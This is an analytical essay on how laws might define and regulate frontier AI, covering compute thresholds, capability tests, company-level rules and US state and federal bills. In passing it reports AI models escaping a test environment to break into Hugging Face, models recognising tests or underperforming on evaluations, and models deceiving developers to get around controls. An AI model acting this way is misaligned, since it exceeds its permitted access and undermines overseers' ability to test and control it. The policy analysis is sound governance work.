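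A filter can make many more mistakes than a measure of risk and still be useful. If it flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money before the evaluation clears it. Compute works well as a filter because it can be estimated early and easily, and a developer whose training run needs a few chips for a few days can see at once that the rules don't apply. Fully testing every model's capabilities would be more accurate, but it would require thousands of tests, which could only be run after training.

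According to Ansari, Pistillo and co-authors take a similar position. They regard thresholds as practical but want regulators to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari accepts compute for screening models before closer examination. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is much more sceptical. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. If she is right, even screening by compute will sometimes select the wrong models. But her argument doesn't provide a better screening method, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would prefer to regulate companies, concede that nobody has yet devised a better trigger based on the properties of models.

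A filter's most serious mistakes are the dangerous models it lets through. A developer can keep a model's training compute down by building on existing models or by relying more on inference. Some developers will do this to avoid the rules, but most will do it because it is cheaper. Using compute as a filter is therefore defensible only if there is a second way to select models that fall below the threshold but turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

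European law addresses small but very capable models by letting the Commission designate them. But in February 2026 the Commission postponed work on the detailed criteria for using that power, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The Commission can still designate such models under the Act's general criteria, but their developers have little guidance on whether to expect this. Unlike developers of large models, they have no number to check before training begins.

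## Defining the dangerous capability or outcome directly

A compute threshold can miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous, so some people would leave compute out of the law and define the danger directly. The simplest such law is a ban on AGI. Campaigners often describe this as a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction.

Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that a ban defined only by the final outcome it forbids would fail as law. Nobody could enforce it until that outcome had happened, she says, and after human extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernandez is a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, and she published the piece on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

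She would instead make developers strictly liable for precursors, meaning the capabilities that make a catastrophe possible. Under strict liability, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. She says American export controls already work like this, because supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended.

One reader objected that most proposals for an AGI ban already limit chips or training compute, citing a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose barring people from owning more than eight top-end chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she was referring to how campaigners talk.

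TsviBT, another writer on the forum, had asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, since the legal system uses them constantly. Whether a killing is murder can depend on what the killer intended, which nobody can observe directly, yet courts convict murderers every day. Hernandez accepts this for ordinary crimes, because society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. She doesn't think a ban on AGI could tolerate such errors, especially if the penalty were only a fine. She compares the situation to multinationals that obey the letter of tax law while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to achieve.

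### Three ways to draft the ban

Suppose a company called Elm plans to train a new model, and lawmakers are considering this clause:

> No one may develop an AI system that could lead to human extinction.

The word "could" makes the clause more usable than Hernandez allows. Many laws punish people for creating a risk, which is why police can arrest a drunk driver before a crash. A prosecutor could likewise charge Elm before anything had gone wrong, but would struggle to prove the case. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, and a long record of accidents shows how alcohol affects driving. There is no such record for extinction. Elm's experts would put the chance near zero, the prosecution's would put it much higher, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between them. The clause might cover models already on sale if any chance of extinction were enough, but it might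 never apply if the prosecutor had to show that extinction was likely.

TsviBT's defence of vague terms also fails here. Courts can decide a term's borderline cases when people agree on its clear ones, as they agree that a car is a vehicle under Hart's rule banning vehicles from the park. But people have not agreed on a clear case of a model that could cause extinction.

A definition based on capabilities works better. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined a category of powerful models partly by what they could do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out the definition, which covered large models that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, "or could be easily modified" to become so. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,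 and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards.

The order mostly required companies to report on such models, but lawmakers could use the same wording in a licensing rule. That rule would fairly clearly cover Claude Mythos 5, which the government restricted because of its hacking abilities, and clearly exclude Karpathy's name generator. Courts could decide the cases in between, but that might take years, and Elm would have to order its chips without knowing whether it needed a licence.

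Hernandez wants something more exact. She suggests autonomous replication, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception as possible precursors, though only as illustrations. A clause of this kind might read:

> No one may operate an AI system that, in any of 100 official trials, copies itself to a computer outside its operator's control and keeps running there for 24 hours without human help.

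Elm and its lawyers can see exactly what this forbids. They will notice that a system is legal if it needs a person to click one button. They may also work out that a system that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of not succeeding in any of the 100 trials (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Lawmakers could close such gaps by adding "or does anything equivalent", but that would bring back the vagueness they were trying to remove.

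An exact rule can also miss its purpose. In the discussion below her essay, Hernandez pointed out that the former American ban on assault weapons was usable as law because it listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. One reader answered that much of the list was about how a gun looked, that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and that the ban largely failed to reduce gun violence.

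### What the nuclear limits do

Hernandez takes her main model from nuclear arms control. She argues that treaties succeeded because they banned measurable things: nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The comparison is useful, but most of these numbers are not bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and uses the figure to plan inspections. Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium under inspection. The missile limits come from an informal agreement among exporting countries, not a treaty.

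AI rules could borrow the idea of using a number to decide where inspectors look, but an equally meaningful number would be much harder to find. Eight kilograms of plutonium weighs the same in every laboratory, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how reliably a model must be able to copy itself before people lose control of it, so the 100 trials and 24 hours in the draft clause are guesses.

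Plutonium is also scarce. One of Hernandez's readers, who had worked in fields close to national security, said that getting the material unnoticed is harder than building a basic bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Inspectors cannot count or lock up a capability before someone uses it, as they can with plutonium.

### How developers write and test a capability threshold

American law limits lead in the accessible parts of young children's toys to 100 parts per million, and Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a precedent for rules based on a model's measured properties. To write a similar limit for AI, somebody has to describe the capability, choose tests for it, and decide which results count.

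AI companies have already tried to define dangerous capabilities directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce, world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

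In one of the company's tests, experts planned attacks with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Other tests were automated.

| Test | Result that would stand out | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts plan an attack with the model | No pass mark stated | Biologists' median was 2; two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0 |
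| Two long tasks about acquiring a virus | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | All five criteria met for one pathogen |

Anthropic also ran a crop-defense exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered plant disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

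Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, although this result seems to bear directly on it, because the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. Its reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and presented some guesses as figures. Users who knew the subject caught more of these mistakes. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated the model as if it had.

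These are reasonable judgements, but the scores did not determine them. In June, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next model, released in November, did not cross CB-2 either. But he complains that the company has never made clear what higher score would have changed its mind, and he doubts that its methods would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

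Even a score in the danger range may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and used simulated people rather than real people. These are good reasons to distrust any score on the test, including a low one.

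A numerical threshold doesn't remove the need for judgement. For automated AI research, Anthropic asks, among other things, whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just short of doubling, but possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected to that decision.

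A company can handle such cases by being cautious. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biology even though it judged the model fell short of CB-2. The summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* notes that since version 3.0 the company's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A regulator has less freedom to do this. If a law requires a licence above a certain capability, officials have to decide whether Elm's model needs one and defend that decision in court.

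### Low scores, late results and convenient tests

Unlike lead, a model may behave differently when it is tested. It may refuse to answer a dangerous question that it could have answered well. Anthropic therefore used an earlier version without safeguards for several of its tests, and even that version sometimes refused or did worse than it could have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. People can also make a model more capable after release by giving it better tools.

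A high score on a dangerous-capability test is much more informative than a low one. A model that finds and exploits a serious software flaw in a fair test has shown that it can do so, but a failure may only reflect a poor prompt. A regulator could therefore let a high score trigger duties automatically without treating a low score as proof of safety.

The results also come late. As the Institute for Law and AI observes, a model's capabilities generally can't be measured until it has been trained, which makes a capability threshold an awkward basis for rules on development. If the law bans developing a capability, Elm may learn that it has broken the law only when it tests the finished model. Anthropic already tests several versions of a model during training, and a law could require developers to do this and to stop if a version crossed a threshold. Abilities could still appear suddenly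 between tests.

The third weakness is that developers have mostly written their own thresholds. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares two versions of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The older version was about helping teams with moderate resources and expert support, while the newer one is about whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but replacing such a specialist sounds considerably harder than helping a team that already has experts. In June, the company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it might have met the older version.

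Small choices in a test's design can also change its results. When Anthropic updated its test of virology questions, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic does not think these differences are meaningful, and it is probably right. But if a law had set the limit at 0.57, the update would have changed which of the two models was legal.

Outside testers help, though they may depend on the developer for access and information. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this judgment mainly on one programming task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A regulator could get more independent evidence by choosing the tests,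 keeping some secret and appointing the testers. It would also need biologists and security experts who could judge the quality of the tests.

### Combining several measures in one definition

A law can combine capability with other criteria. The Institute for Law and AI compares definitions based on technical inputs such as compute, on capabilities or risk, and on what regulators know about a model or who will use it.

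How a definition combines these elements can matter as much as which ones it includes. In May 2024, the California senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or enough that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. The final version, which the governor vetoed later that year, dropped the comparison with 2024 and covered a new model only if training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

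Suppose Elm finds a better training method and uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶. The May version covers Elm's model, but the final one doesn't. The final version was designed to avoid the opposite mistake of covering too many models. As chips get cheaper, a university might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $20 million, and the final version wouldn't cover it. As technology improves, joining two measures with "or" covers more models, while joining them with "and" exempts more.

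A definition could instead be based on what regulators know about a model. In the United States, companies need permission to manufacture a new chemical, meaning one that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Lawmakers could treat AI models the same way, requiring developers to get permission until regulators understood their kind of model well enough to list it. One of Hernandez's readers suggested a similar approach, starting with a deliberately broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improved. This approach suits AI because its developers are still often surprised by it. It would be harder to apply than the chemicals law, though, because officials can check a chemical's formula against the list. The Institute thinks officials would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a set procedure for classifying models.

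A definition can also include the number and type of users. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This figure shows how many firms would suffer if the model failed, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Lawmakers could use these measures at different stages. Elm would notify the regulator before training if it planned to use enough compute or try something unfamiliar. It would test for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. After release, a model with many users would be monitored more closely. The regulator would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model that every measure had missed.

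### Who may update the definition

Someone has to keep these definitions up to date. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of supercomputers according to how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. The Institute for Law and AI recounts that ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Whoever updates a definition therefore needs to be able to replace the measure as well as the number, as Bommasani and colleagues also recommend. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds, but changing the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new law.

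An agency can usually change its rules faster than Congress can amend a law, but not fast enough for AI. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, publish the final rule, and wait at least 30 days. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules usually adds several more months. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Agencies can skip some steps if they have good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for new controls on AI chips. Congress could also set shorter deadlines for a particular law.

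American courts have also made updating riskier. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Institute illustrates the change with an earlier dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small" motors, and in 2010 the department decided that this included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court might decide for itself which reading fits the law better.

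A developer could bring a similar case over "frontier model". If Congress passed a law like the May version of SB 1047 and did not say who should calculate the equivalent of a 2024 model each year, companies could challenge every new figure. Congress can prevent much of this litigation by explicitly giving an agency the power to define the term and revise the definition. If that power is too narrow, the agency may be able to raise a compute threshold but not respond when compute stops being a good guide. A power that is too broad lets unelected officials decide which models to regulate, and a court may rule that Congress has given away too much of its authority.

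The EU has already given its regulator a fairly broad power of this kind. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, which it has not yet done, and can add benchmarks to the law when the technology changes.

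## Regulating the developer instead of the software

Definitions of dangerous models go out of date as the models change, but the companies that train them change much more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and they propose writing the law around those firms. If a company spent enough on AI research, the rules would apply to the company as a whole and cover how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models.

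Their sample wording covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means training advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of letting them do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as a typical person or better. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or also require that the developer has trained a model above a compute threshold.

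Suppose Elm, the company planning a new model, spent $700 million on such research last year and has budgeted $1.3 billion for this year. Its planned spending brings it under the rules in January, even if the new training run doesn't start until summer. An official can check this from budgets and chip contracts without examining any software.

### Why a rule about companies needs no list of software

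Rules about models have to settle when a changed model becomes a new one, which the EU does partly by measuring the compute used for the change. A rule about companies could avoid this question by requiring Elm to report at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and how it looked for them. Elm would also have to report any major decision between those dates that was likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. Both duties would apply whether Elm called a changed system a new model, an update or a scaffold.

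Ball and Ramakrishnan's other example is the model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. A law could require Elm to publish an up-to-date spec for every model it offers to the public, and let Elm decide whether one document covers them all.

Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithm from Elm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor its models. Elm might also own a very capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each could pass its own test even if using them together would be dangerous.

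A spending trigger also doesn't discourage Elm from testing for dangerous abilities, because the rules apply whatever the tests find. If a law applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for one.

The proposal still needs some definitions. Its description of covered research is close to a definition of AGI, and it includes no way to measure typical human cognition. A carmaker might argue that its driving software isn't meant for a wide range of tasks. A large technology company would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary to count if she works on both web search and language models. But these arguments matter only to firms near the $1 billion spending threshold. Anthropic, with about $800 billion in computing commitments, could not plausibly claim to be below it.

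### Banks, medicines and AI companies

American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with requirements that vary by size. It regulates medicines mainly as products, so a company needs approval for each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the danger arises. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and what a firm does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

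A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like a bank account, because the developer can weaken a filter or suffer a break-in at any time, and either would affect every customer at once. Published weights would still need a check before publication, as a pill does before sale, and the same supervisors could require it.

Bank supervision also gives reason for some caution. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which stricter rules automatically apply to American banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers, but it also found that the looser rules had made supervision less effective, and that examiners who had noticed problems did not do enough to get them fixed. A threshold for regulating companies can be set in the wrong place, just as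 a compute threshold can, and supervisors still have to act on what they learn.

### Four ways to write a duty

A law that covers Elm must also specify what Elm has to do. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts regulations into four kinds, based on whether they tell a company what to do or what to achieve, and whether they deal with one narrow step or the whole problem.

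| Kind of duty | Example for an AI developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed action | Test agents only in an environment designed to keep them off the internet | The action may not work, or may go out of date |
| Required outcome | No model under test may reach the internet | Someone has to be able to measure the outcome |
| Management process | Assess catastrophic risks, write a plan to reduce them, follow it and review it every year | The company may produce documents without becoming safer |
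| General duty of care | Take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm | The company may not learn what is reasonable until a court decides |

The first two examples would have worked differently in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was already using an environment that was supposed to keep its models off the internet, so it could have told an inspector it was taking the prescribed action. But it would have broken the outcome rule in late May, when its staff saw models reaching the internet. Officials would then have had grounds to stop the tests weeks before the break-in. Few AI risks have outcomes this easy to observe. For example, a rule that no model may help anyone build a biological weapon needs a test for that help, and developers' existing tests leave a lot of room for judgement.

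Lawmakers can impose a general duty instead of specifying actions or outcomes. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care caused such harm. US Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, but Elm has to guess what a judge would later consider reasonable. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if the harm could far exceed what it could pay.

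*Leashes, Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based regulation for AI because the technology and its uses are so varied. Under such rules, a company has to look for its risks and deal with them, and officials check whether it has done so. These rules make sense when the company understands its own risks better than officials do and nobody can measure the results well.

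Process rules can produce paperwork without safety, as with the worthless safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, but their record isn't all bad. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American states that had made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories under these rules cut their releases by more than factories elsewhere, even though the rules generally did not require them to carry out their plans. However, the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than toxic releases, so an AI developer may have only its own estimate of whether its plan is working.

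A law that holds a company to its own plan also gives it a reason to promise little. If Elm commits to stopping a training run whenever a test gives a worrying result, it may have to stop, whereas if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures", it can discuss the result and continue training. Officials can prevent this by setting minimum standards for the plan, but they need to know enough about AI to write them.

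### What three American states require

Process rules are now the usual way to regulate frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce the worst risks. According to a Carnegie Endowment report (2025), state lawmakers moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

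California's SB 53 sets developers' duties according to the computation used to train their models and their revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

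New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar categories but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

The revenue test in these laws measures a company's sales, which can be quite different from its development spending. A start-up that had raised $2 billion to train a frontier model but had no product yet would not count as large in California or New York. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have left it out altogether because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, the draft required revenue above $50 million even for an ordinary frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the start-up as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

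The laws also differ on which incidents count. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the state laws, a critical safety incident mostly has to involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The June draft did not require harm, but it left out deception. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might not have had to report a similar incident in California unless officials decided that the deception rule applied. This gap is serious because regulators can learn with the least harm from incidents that do little damage, which is why aviation investigators study near misses.

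The American Enterprise Institute favors starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, disagreed in a letter to the US Senate in September. They want the government to set binding safety standards and independent auditors to examine models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. The disagreement is partly about timing. Officials who start with disclosure would learn what good practice looks like before making it compulsory, but they would have no standard to enforce if a dangerous model arrived first.

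### Three federal bills and a White House accord

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This was a big change from June, when the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

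The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The version introduced in July gave developers duties that varied with their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Of the three bills, FRONTIER gives developers the most discretion and sets no binding federal safety standards.

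Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which might have helped a victim such as Hugging Face claim compensation.

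The White House took a voluntary approach. Six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds, on or after 29 September. Hashim and colleagues report that in December the administration gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The companies had also agreed to form internal safety teams by then, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors will check them against.

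| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Effect before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The framework must cover risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Disclosure, with no approval needed |
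| Illinois law | Frontier developers | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Mainly disclosure |
| FRONTIER (bill) | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Evaluation by independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Evaluation by independent organisations; a licence | Approval needed for release |
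| SAFE AI (draft) | Frontier developers | Government standards and testing; liability | Tests before internal use; possible limits on the pace of development |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The bills differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE gives the work to the government. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules won't keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers will. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that someone would have to build this market from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the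 government might do the work faster and more independently. But the strength of the requirement would then depend on the agency's staff and tools, which would have to keep pace with every frontier release.

Competition between verifiers could also make them lenient if companies choose and pay their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative on some of the factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI law could copy this fairly easily, since a regulator can assign auditors without understanding the models they examine.

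### Whether the rules reach development or only release

A release rule controls when a model leaves the company, but an unreleased model can still do harm. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill, includes in its definition of a developer a company that takes steps to start a training run. But it defines "deploy" as giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody. A ban on deploying an unapproved system would therefore still have let a company use that system internally.

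MONITOR's licence has the same limit, because a developer needs it only to release a model. However, Schiff wants oversight to reach further into companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

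California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, but only by requiring documents. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Officials can use the summaries to ask better questions, but the law gives them no power to stop the work.

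SAFE goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and officials could limit how fast the company's models gain capabilities or how much it puts into developing them. They could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would, in effect, allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule applies to the company's research programme, which no test of a single finished model could cover.

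Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though an emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators might not start work until July 2028.

The EU's AI Act can also impose duties before release, during training, on developers of models meant for the market. But it probably exempts models that a company uses only for research.

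This exemption matters more if unreleased models are stronger than public ones. In November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than those they had released, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

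Rules that apply only at release, such as a licence requirement, could give a company a reason to keep a dangerous but useful model in-house and let it do research. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but the company could use the model to build a stronger one without any outside check.

A rule about internal deployment still has to define when deployment begins. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so a law that required testing before internal use might have applied too late, or might even have required the kind of test that went wrong. The developer should also have duties that apply during testing. These are easier to write for a company than for a model, because the company is responsible for the laboratory from the start.

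### Split firms and established firms

Elm might try to avoid a $1 billion trigger by dividing its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that regulators and courts have dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, labour law has a test for whether separate firms operate as one enterprise, and courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. A sudden division would also be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

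These methods are harder to apply when the owners really are separate. One firm might supply the chips, another the data and a third the researchers, with each spending less than $1 billion and none controlling the others. A law could deal with this by adding up what all the participants spend on a shared project and requiring them to name one of them as responsible. The regulator would then have to decide what counts as a single project, which brings back some of the difficulty of defining a system.

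Others object that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold spares start-ups and so reduces the pressure towards a market with a few large firms. This is a good answer as long as the duties apply only above the threshold. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would favour established firms, because a newcomer would need one before earning anything from its model, while its rivals would already have products on sale.

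Large firms can also influence the rules. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it arguably made blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. In his view, the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Regulating a handful of companies makes this problem worse in one way, because the regulator will deal with the same firms every week and depend on them for much of its information. Banking supervisors have the same problem, and some work permanently inside the largest banks, as SAFE's evaluators would in AI companies.

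### Small firms and state laboratories

A small company with an efficient method is the hardest case for a spending trigger. If it matched last year's frontier models for $50 million, it and everyone who copied it would fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might one day spread well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous capability, lawmakers could write a second set of company-level rules for them.

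If the capability spread further than that, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models might be necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other essential services against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

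Government laboratories raise a different problem, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss. A state laboratory may spend well over $1 billion, so the trigger could cover it, although a revenue test like California's would miss it if it sold nothing. But the usual penalties make little sense for a state laboratory. A fine would move money from one public account to another, and the officials who would have to stop a project might answer to the minister who ordered it.

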